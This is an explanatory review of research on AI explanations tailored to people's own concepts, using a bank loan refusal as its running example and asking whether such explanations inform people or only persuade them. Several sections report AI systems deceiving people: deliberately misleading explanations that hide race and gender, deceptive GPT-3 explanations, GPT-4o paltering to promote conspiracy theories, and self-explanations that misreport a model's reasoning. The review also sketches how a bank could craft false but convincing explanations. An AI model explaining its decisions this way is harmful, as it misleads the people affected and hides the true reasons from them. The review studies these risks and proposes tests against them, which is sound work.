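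| Sreedharan and colleagues | Nothing; other students supplied the concepts | Saliency maps | Finish a puzzle | Faster |

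## Explanations that convince without informing

To learn how online shoppers spot fake reviews, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked ten people to think aloud while they judged real and fake ones. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that admitted a product's faults, and distrusted long reviews, polished photographs, contradictions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which then classified other reviews and explained each verdict.

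Another 166 people compared these explanations with word highlighting, which colours the words that counted most in a classifier's decision. They saw both kinds side by side for six reviews and rated them from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (ChatGPT's text much better). ChatGPT's text averaged +1.31 for understandability, +1.22 for trust and +1.04 for persuasiveness. The understandability score was 1.29 standard deviations above neutral, a very large effect.

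People probably preferred the text because it gave a reason, while the highlighting left them to work out why a word was coloured. For example, one reviewer had bought a toy for a daughter's Christmas and also for a son's birthday, and ChatGPT's explanation called this a contradiction. But it isn't necessarily one, since a parent can buy the same toy twice.

The ratings also don't show that anyone understood the classifier better. Naveed and colleagues had told ChatGPT to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language", so the ratings partly measure how well it followed that instruction. The researchers did not measure faithfulness, and they designed the prompt to follow people's reasoning rather than the classifier's. ChatGPT may well have relied on the interviewees' cues, because the prompt also told it to classify by them, but nobody checked. The highlighting came from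 a different classifier, so the two explanations described different decision processes. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so nobody saw it argue for a wrong verdict.

People's ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99. They seem to have formed one overall impression and based both ratings on it. One of the understandability questions was whether the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, which people could hardly judge without knowing how the AI had decided.

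### Judging an explanation by its use

Naveed and colleagues argue that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. In their view, an explanation has to help the person receiving it to judge, justify or act. A faithful explanation that nobody can interpret doesn't do this, and may leave people thinking they have understood when they haven't.

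They also admit the opposite danger, that an explanation people find natural may have little to do with what the model did. They therefore propose "double accountability", meaning that an explanation should fit both the model's reasoning and the evidence in the world, and that researchers should test for both.

This defence is reasonable for detecting fake reviews. A shopper mainly wants to know whether a review is fake, and a contradiction in the review is evidence that it is, even if ChatGPT didn't use the contradiction to decide. The shopper can also reread the review and disagree.

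When a bank's model refuses a loan, "you owe too much for what you earn" is the wrong explanation if the model never scored the applicant's debt, however much the applicant owes. It is also useless, because paying off the debt would not change the model's decision.

Explanations that repeat shoppers' own ideas can mislead them. One interviewee had trusted a review because its English was so plain that they thought nobody would have paid for it. They had believed that fake reviews are long and polished, but gave up this belief after seeing the right answers. An explanation based on such cues could restore the mistaken belief.

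### Why familiar concepts might increase the risk

The argument that own-concept explanations are especially likely to mislead has three steps.

1. Familiar concepts make people feel that they understand.
2. People who feel that they understand check less.
3. Developers who choose explanations by people's ratings reward both effects, whether or not the explanations are true.

An explanation can mislead people even if nobody intends to deceive them. In 2017, Bernease Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which represent the model as faithfully as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which are also shaped by what the audience prefers or expects. Herman warned that researchers who improve explanations by asking people to evaluate them may build people's biases into the explanations without noticing.

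The loan sentence shows how easily a descriptive explanation can become a persuasive one. "Many borrowers in your district fail to repay" describes "high district default rate" in plainer words. Leaving out the district because the applicant would rather hear about debt is persuasion, even though the remaining sentence is just as plain and may be entirely true.

### Feeling informed

People overrate their understanding even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how each one works. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil found that this illusion of explanatory depth was much stronger for devices than for facts or procedures. They thought that people mistake understanding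 the visible parts for understanding the mechanism.

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explanations of AI. They showed people without technical training how much each factor had contributed to individual predictions, and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. These people too became less confident in their understanding when the researchers examined it. The explanations were standard ones, much like the bank's list of weights, so the illusion does not depend on familiar concepts. An applicant who reads "debt −1.2" could feel as well informed as one who gets an explanation in familiar terms.

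Some evidence suggests that plain language increases people's feeling of understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people technical charts of how various models had reached their decisions, with and without a description written by a language model. The description raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the systems more partly because they felt they understood them. The researchers could not change the feeling of understanding on its own, so this evidence is only correlational.

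Truss and colleagues did not test whether people's understanding improved, though it may have. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, describe an earlier study in which Martens and others turned lists of feature weights into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the lists in 93% of cases, and their tested understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly. Familiar language can therefore increase both felt and tested understanding, but it becomes a danger when it only makes people feel that they understand more.

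### Whether people check less

Marusich and colleagues ran their own experiment on how such explanations affect people's decisions. They asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Three of the four groups also read its reasons, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons used everyday facts such as study time and education.

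The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. But people followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This overreliance occurred even though people learned after every decision whether they had been right.

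The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance any further, perhaps because people found it overdone. Only the plain, neutral style clearly raised reliance, and most designers of own-concept explanations would aim for that style.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's answer. In the study, 27 students answered visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing, three times: by themselves, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

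| When the students answered | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

A second experiment compared several kinds of help on similar puzzles, with 20 students per group. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, which is how often students rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. The rate was 16.2% for students who read a language model's explanation and 37.5% for those who instead saw the AI's probability for each option.

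This result is only tentative evidence that explanations discourage checking, because the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so one group may have faced wrong answers that were easier to spot.

The third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions like those in the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who read a language model's explanation got 72.5% of the questions right and corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 48.5% and 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. Students also did better with these explanations than with ones written by human experts.

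Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems. A student can compare a written argument with the question and see where it goes wrong, but for a visual problem has to translate "the shapes rotate from left to right" back into a picture. This is plausible, although the experiments also used different models and kinds of question. The students also rated these explanations highest for understanding, so their ratings were a good guide in this case.

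Feeling that they understand therefore makes people check less in some settings but not in others. None of these experiments varied how familiar the concepts were, so they show only the effects that readable explanations can have.

### What ratings reward

A developer who can generate explanations cheaply will probably try several and keep the one that people like best. How this affects faithfulness depends on whether people tend to like faithful explanations more. Suppose ratings and faithfulness have a correlation of ρ and follow a normal distribution. Then, with both gains in standard deviations:

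*average gain in faithfulness = ρ × average gain in rating*

The best-rated of 12 explanations will be about 1.63 standard deviations above average in rating. If the correlation between rating and faithfulness (ρ) is 0.5, that explanation will also be about 0.8 standard deviations more faithful than average. If ρ is 0, it will be no more faithful than one picked at random, and if ρ is −0.3, it will be about half a standard deviation less faithful than average.

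People who cannot see inside a model have little basis for finding accurate explanations more convincing than inaccurate ones. They may even find accurate explanations less convincing when the true reason is unfamiliar or unwelcome. For example, many applicants would probably rather read that a decision depended on their own debts than on their neighbours'.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection with political arguments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their study, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models set up to change their minds. In some conversations, a second model chose from 12 or more possible replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this moved people's opinions by another 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made the models more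 persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Accuracy about politics is different from faithfulness to a model, and these developers selected for changes of opinion rather than for approval. Approval and changes of opinion don't always go together. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), in experiments with charity appeals, a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what they gave. A highly rated explanation might similarly please the loan applicant without changing what the applicant does next.

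### Explanations that mislead on purpose

Some experiments have deliberately given people convincing but misleading explanations. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built such explanations for a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions. The explanations closely matched the model's decisions but replaced those two features with correlated ones. People with knowledge of the field were more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations.

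A bank could use the same trick with the loan model. Suppose that 90% of applicants either rent in a high-default district or own a home elsewhere. The bank could then hide the district's role by saying that it penalises people who rent. The district changes the decision only for people with recent accounts and no debt. If they make up a quarter of all applicants, the false explanation would be wrong for about 10% of that quarter, so it would match 97.5% of the bank's decisions. "You rent your home" is also a more familiar idea than a default rate.

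A falsehood can also be simpler than the truth. Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati pointed out in 2019 that model reconciliation can produce satisfying lies without the rule that every correction must be true of the system.

To explain truthfully why it refused an applicant with no debt, the bank has to mention both the recent accounts and the district. But it could falsely claim that the recent accounts subtracted 1.2 points instead of 0.9, which would bring the total to −0.2 and explain the refusal in a single statement. The applicant would be satisfied sooner and would never hear about the district. A search that rewards short explanations would rank this false explanation above the true one.

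*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more convincing a false verdict is when it comes with a false explanation. The researchers asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each statement true or false, sometimes deceptively, and participants could change their rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict. The others also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated with the language model GPT-3.

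A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a deceptive verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They suggest the reason may be that false claims are more novel or more emotional.

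People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. This fits the argument about felt understanding, though they rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it. People were less easily deceived when the reason did not logically support the verdict, so they were paying some attention to the content.

The results for headlines are probably more reliable than those for trivia. Danry and colleagues give "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a trivia item and mark it as true. Flight recorders are actually bright orange, as stated in the supposedly deceptive explanation.

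An explainer can mislead people without saying anything false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a language model. When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points. Part of the difference came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory.

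The remaining effect did not depend on false claims. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under that instruction, belief rose by about 5 points. The model picked suggestive facts and left out the context that would have made them harmless. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A bank does the same thing if it knows about all three penalties but mentions only the debt, hoping the applicant will not ask about the district.

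In the conspiracy experiments, too, people's ratings of the AI were a poor sign of whether it was misleading them. In the first two studies, people found the AI more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Across all four studies combined, however, the AI got slightly better ratings overall when it argued against the theory.

### How much personalisation adds

These deception experiments did not use wording tailored to individuals. If explanations are dangerous because they use familiar concepts, those that draw on a person's own background should be more convincing than general ones.

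Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) ran the most direct test in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people about their work or studies and their hobbies, then described an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. A group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. The participants decided whether to approve this budget, rated their confidence in the experts, and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts' view.

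Every assistant used the same arguments. Some said they would explain them based on the person's background, then used analogies and terms from that field. A nurse, for example, might read about the barrier's sensors in terms of patient monitors. The researchers also made some assistants warm, with praise and emojis, and others neutral.

The neutral assistant that made no personal references was the most persuasive. Adding either references to people's backgrounds or warmth made it less persuasive, while adding both restored most of the effect. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither background nor warmth detectably changed this.

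This is the best evidence against the claim that familiar terms make an AI more convincing, but it has some limits. An analogy with nursing may be less clear than a direct sentence in everyday words, because the reader has to work through the comparison. Announcing the personal connection may also have seemed contrived. The assistant was also arguing about a budget, not explaining its own decision.

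Much larger experiments on politics had similar results. In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models received a person's initial opinion and stated reasons for it, which amounts to a fairly good user model. Others learned from data that also included age, gender and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by only another 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect far more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

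Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also traced AI's persuasiveness to the amount of information it provides. Language models changed more minds than champion debaters did, and their replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that a long, detailed and false explanation of a decision might be more convincing than a short one in the recipient's own words.

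Other studies report larger effects of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and others in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. Both the persuader and the information differed, so the comparison does not show how much the information contributed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Matz and others in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than general messages did, including in how much they would pay or donate.

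An experiment's result can depend on its comparison group. Yazan and colleagues describe work by Lin and others in which three experiments seemed to show that personalisation was the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, the researchers added a group that received no personalised answers and found no significant difference.

A poor user model can also make a message less convincing. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations did better than general ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. A bank that misjudges which concepts an applicant uses may therefore lose the applicant's trust rather than win it unfairly.

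These results weaken the case that explanations mislead because they are personalised. General explanations in plain language already increase people's reliance on AI, and fitting them to the individual seems to add little. But people in the political studies had opinions to defend and could think of counterarguments. A loan applicant usually has no other explanation for the refusal, and may accept the bank's, however it is worded, as long as they understand it.

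### When familiar terms help people catch mistakes

Familiar concepts make an explanation convincing, but they could also make its errors easier to find. For example, someone who doesn't know what "excessive obligations" are can't object that they have none.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who accept an AI's answer are often making a reasonable choice about whether checking it is worth the effort. They asked people to solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they had more money at stake.

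A simple version of this idea is that people check an explanation if:

*suspected chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking*

Suppose a mistaken refusal would cost a loan applicant $500, and the applicant thinks there is a 2% chance that the refusal was a mistake. Checking is then worth up to $10 of effort. If understanding the bank's technical explanation takes $20 worth of effort, the applicant won't check. If a plain explanation reduces this to $5, they will.

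But the familiar wording may also make the applicant less suspicious. If it lowers the applicant's estimate of the chance of an error from 2% to 0.5%, checking is worth only $2.50, and the applicant again does nothing. The arguments for and against familiar terms concern different parts of this calculation, and no experiment has measured both.

In a 2023 review of research on AI-assisted decisions, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not allow this. This may explain Cohen and colleagues' contrasting results. The students could verify an argument about a written question, but a verbal account of a visual puzzle gave them less help in checking the answer.

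*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested an AI system that helped people check facts. The system's explanations quoted the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the verdict. People who read these explanations did not rely on wrong advice any more than people who saw no explanation, whereas earlier studies had found that summaries without such detail could mislead. According to the paper, a system could still quote selectively.

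An explanation in familiar terms would help the loan applicant find some mistakes. If the bank's file listed somebody else's car loan, an applicant with no debts would notice the error on reading "you owe too much for what you earn." But if the debt were real and the model had never scored it, the explanation would be false, and the applicant could not discover that by checking bills and bank statements.

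## How to check that a tailored explanation is accurate

Anyone who can run the bank's model can check an explanation that the loan applicant has to take on trust. They can change a detail in the applicant's file, ask people to predict the model's decision from the explanation, and then run the model on the changed file to see if they were right. The more closely the predictions match the model's decisions, the higher the explanation's counterfactual simulatability. The test works for an explanation in any vocabulary because it only compares predictions with decisions.

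### Comparing readers' predictions with the model's answers

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this test to explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to get there, but it answered that it is not. The explanation was therefore misleading about how GPT-4 answers such questions, even though its claim about Morocco was reasonable.

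For each explanation, the researchers had language models write up to ten related questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The main measure covers only the questions with an implied answer:

*precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's / questions with an implied answer*

A second measure, generality, is higher when those questions are more varied. An explanation that only restates the case may be precise, but the reader learns little from it about other cases.

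On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, so plausibility ratings could not replace the test. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which suggests that the measure can detect a bad explanation.

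Precision can still flatter an explanation, because people may predict well without it. Take the seven files that differ from the loan applicant's in debt, recent accounts, district or some combination of these. Someone who knows only that the bank refused this applicant, and predicts a refusal every time, will be right about four of the seven. After reading "you owe too much for what you earn", they will probably be right about six. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation achieves:

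*normalised gain = (accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)*

For the loan sentence, this is (6/7 − 4/7) / (1 − 4/7), or 67%. That is a high score, but the one wrong prediction is again about paying off the debt. A bank should therefore test the changes its applicants are likely to make and report failures on those changes separately from the average.

### Language models that explain themselves

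Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease given a short description, and explained its answers. Five language models then predicted the tested model's answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, with the similar cases drawn from real datasets.

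Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. But for the models whose figures the paper lists, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

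The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Models' explanations therefore seem to contain some information about themselves that an unrelated model's explanations lack, but an unrelated model could have provided most of the benefit. A good score is evidence that an explanation is useful for prediction, but only weak evidence that the model is reporting its own reasoning.

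People may gain much less than these figures suggest. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, but with only 700 predictions each time, the difference could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When language models made the predictions instead, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one.

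Some explanations misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A bank that tests its explanations only on language models could miss such mistakes.

The test suits yes-or-no decisions best. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says its summaries should include the key event. A reader can infer that a summary of an article about the Paris Olympics' opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't infer the summary's exact wording. For generated text like this, testers have to check whether the expected content appears.

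### Two versions of one refusal

A bank that tailors its explanations will describe the same decision differently to different people. The versions may use different words and select different factors, but they must not imply opposite decisions.

Suppose the applicant reads "You owe too much for what you earn", while a loan officer reads the starting score, the three penalties and the pass mark. The bank asks several readers of each version what the model would decide after certain changes, and lets them answer "cannot tell". It then repeats the test with the corrected version for applicants, which adds that paying off the debt would not be enough because of the recent accounts and the district. The likely answers are as follows.

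| Change to the file | Applicant's version | Officer's version | Corrected applicant's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt paid off | Approve | Refuse (−0.5) | Refuse |
| Accounts no longer recent | Refuse | Refuse (−0.8) | Cannot tell |
| Move to a low-default district | Refuse | Refuse (−1.1) | Cannot tell |
| Debt paid off and accounts no longer recent | Approve | Approve (+0.4) | Cannot tell |

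The first two versions contradict each other about paying off the debt, so the bank should not send both. The corrected version passes because it never contradicts the officer's, although it answers fewer questions. A version so vague that readers could predict nothing from it would also pass, so the bank should count how many changes each version lets people predict.

Outsiders can use this test without access to the model. A consumer group, for example, could collect refusal letters and look for contradictions. For a yes-or-no decision, one of two opposite predictions must be wrong, so if two versions conflict on 10% of files, their error rates add up to at least 10%. Agreement proves much less, because both versions could list renting a home as the reason for refusal when the real factor was the district. A bank can run its own model, so it should also compare each version with the model's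 decisions.

The test also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same file, but language models often don't. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could reach a normalised gain of only 78%. With such a model, testers need to run each case several times before concluding that the explanation is inaccurate.

### Fixing the content before the wording

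A program can extract the factors behind a decision and a language model can then reword them for each person, or one language model can choose both the content and the wording of each version. Fixing the content first gives the bank a list to check every version against, and lets the program report a missing concept before anyone hides it.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* comes closest to comparing these approaches. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. To find what had influenced each answer, the researchers altered parts of the passage and checked how the answer changed. One kind of explanation quoted the most influential sentence in a fixed template. For another, GPT-4o-mini was told to put the selected evidence into one fluent sentence without adding anything. The models also generated their own explanations, either by justifying an answer afterwards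 or by reasoning step by step before giving it. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

| Explanation | Average gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Influential sentence in a template | 13.8 points |
| Selected evidence reworded by a language model | 2.1 points |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.5 points |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 points |

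Rewording removed most of the benefit, perhaps because one concise sentence left out details in the quotation. The bank therefore has to test the final wording as well as fix the content.

When a language model writes letters explaining the decisions of a bank's separate scoring model, fixing the content first is the safer choice, because the language model can only guess the scoring model's reasons unless the bank supplies them. The result for step-by-step reasoning seems to favour letting one model do everything, but it came from models explaining their own answers. Much of the gain also came from useful information about the passage. Reasoning by the model Llama raised exact predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

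### Correcting readers who infer too much

People can draw conclusions that a true explanation doesn't support, and they may do this most when the explanation is clear. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, tested four kinds of explanation on 200 people. The kinds people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. People who misread the limits of an explanation were more confident than those who recognised them.

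In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Four of them saw on a chart that a feature had lowered an applicant's score and inferred how changing that feature would affect the score, which the chart did not show. Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct such beliefs. Some people used the extra charts to confirm what they already thought.

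The researchers then built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks each question against a list of what the current explanation can and cannot support. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why, then shows one that can. An applicant who had read "you owe too much for what you earn" might ask, "So will I get the loan if I pay it off?" A similar system would reply that the sentence isn't enough to answer this, then show the effect of paying off the debt.

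In an experiment with 316 people, some saw how much each feature had raised or lowered an applicant's score, and others saw curves of how the score would change if one feature changed. A third of each group had only the explanation, a third also had a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third had the full Navigator. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

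| Correct "cannot tell" answers | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the Navigator, people also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer (for example, 80.4% against 67.6% for feature contributions), so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

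The researchers required the chatbot groups to ask at least five questions for each of two practice applicants, and the groups spent about six or seven minutes asking them. A real applicant may never ask the question that would reveal a mistake, so a bank could put the most common correction in the letter and keep the chatbot for the rest.

### Simulated readers

Testing every version of an explanation on people is slow, so researchers have begun to simulate how people use explanations. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents a model that imitates people predicting an AI's answers from lists of feature scores. In the study, 20 students thought aloud while doing this task. Some added up the scores, some looked for similar earlier cases, and some ignored the explanation. The model includes a version of each strategy and a memory that fades, so that an example four times as old counts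 half as much.

The researchers then fitted CoAX to the answers of 335 people. Its average accuracy in each condition closely followed theirs (a correlation of 0.988). Among people who saw how strongly each feature mattered but not in which direction, a strategy that ignored the explanation fitted best in 22% to 35% of sessions.

CoXAM, from Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, covers both weights and if-then rules. It chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

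*value of a strategy = chance of being right − cost per second × seconds needed*

Suppose adding up weights is right 80% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while following a rule is right 76% of the time and takes 9. Subtracting 0.03 per second from each accuracy gives 0.47 for adding up weights and 0.49 for following the rule, so the simulated person follows the rule.

In a study with 340 people, CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy at predicting the AI's answer to within about 2 percentage points. Its typical error was larger, at 5.5 points, when people had to change one feature to reverse the answer. People found this task hard. For wine quality, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules.

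The researchers tested both models on the same answers they had used to fit them, so the close match doesn't show how well the models would predict reactions to a new explanation. CoAX also loses some of its advantage on a measure that penalises adjustable settings. On that measure, two general-purpose machine-learning models scored better than CoAX for explanations that showed each feature's direction (21.3 and 22.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

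Neither model represents which concepts a person holds, so both would give the same result for "many borrowers in your district fail to repay" and "high district default rate". The models could still help a bank decide how many factors to list, or help it find tasks that need testing on people.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

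The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual test. The loan applicant would learn that paying off the debt would not have changed the decision unless they also had no recent accounts. "You owe too much for what you earn" would probably fall short, since it leaves out both facts. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

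Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when an official makes the decision with an AI system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

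Under the Act's general timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal covered the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk but did not name Article 86, so lawyers could dispute how far Article 86 binds a bank during such a delay.

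Neither law requires a bank to use the individual's own concepts. The explanation has to be about that person's case, but European data protection authorities consider information intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. A bank could meet that standard by using the same plain language for all applicants. It may tailor the wording further, as long as the explanation still describes what the system did.

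### An experiment on concepts and truth

To find out whether familiar concepts help people understand or only convince them, researchers could add false explanations to the test that gives applicants and loan officers either everyday words or the bank's terms. Half of each group would get wording that matches their own concepts. Half of the explanations would be true, and the other half would falsely cite renting a home instead of the district.

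| | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday words | Many borrowers in your district fail to repay | You rent your home |
| Bank's terms | High district default rate | Non-owner housing status |

Every version would also mention the debt and the recent accounts, and be about the same length. The researchers would write the content first, then reword it, and check that people find the true and false factors equally believable.

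Participants would see a few of the model's real decisions, to give attentive readers some chance of noticing a false reason. They would then predict decisions on 20 new files and rate their confidence. Some files must show renting without a high-default district, or the reverse. For example, the model refuses a homeowner with no debt, several recent accounts and a home in a high-default district, because the score is −0.5. Someone who believes the false explanation will probably predict approval. Another group should get no explanation, to show whether a false one is worse than none.

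The useful comparison is how much matched concepts change accuracy for each kind of content.

| Effect of matching, true content | Effect of matching, false content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Less accurate | People absorb more of what they read, whether or not it is true |
| More accurate | No change | Matching helps and adds no clear risk |
| More accurate | More accurate | Matching also helps people notice false reasons |
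| No change | Less accurate | Matching only makes people easier to mislead |
| No change | No change | Tailoring the concepts is not worth the effort |

The first pattern would justify own-concept explanations only where somebody checks the content. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects, the study would need about 70 people in each of the four combinations of matching and truth, or 280 in total, plus the group without an explanation. This assumes that people's average scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points.

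The confidence ratings matter most when the results show that false content does harm. If people who read false explanations in their own concepts make worse predictions but feel more certain, a bank cannot rely on applicants' complaints to discover that its explanations are wrong.
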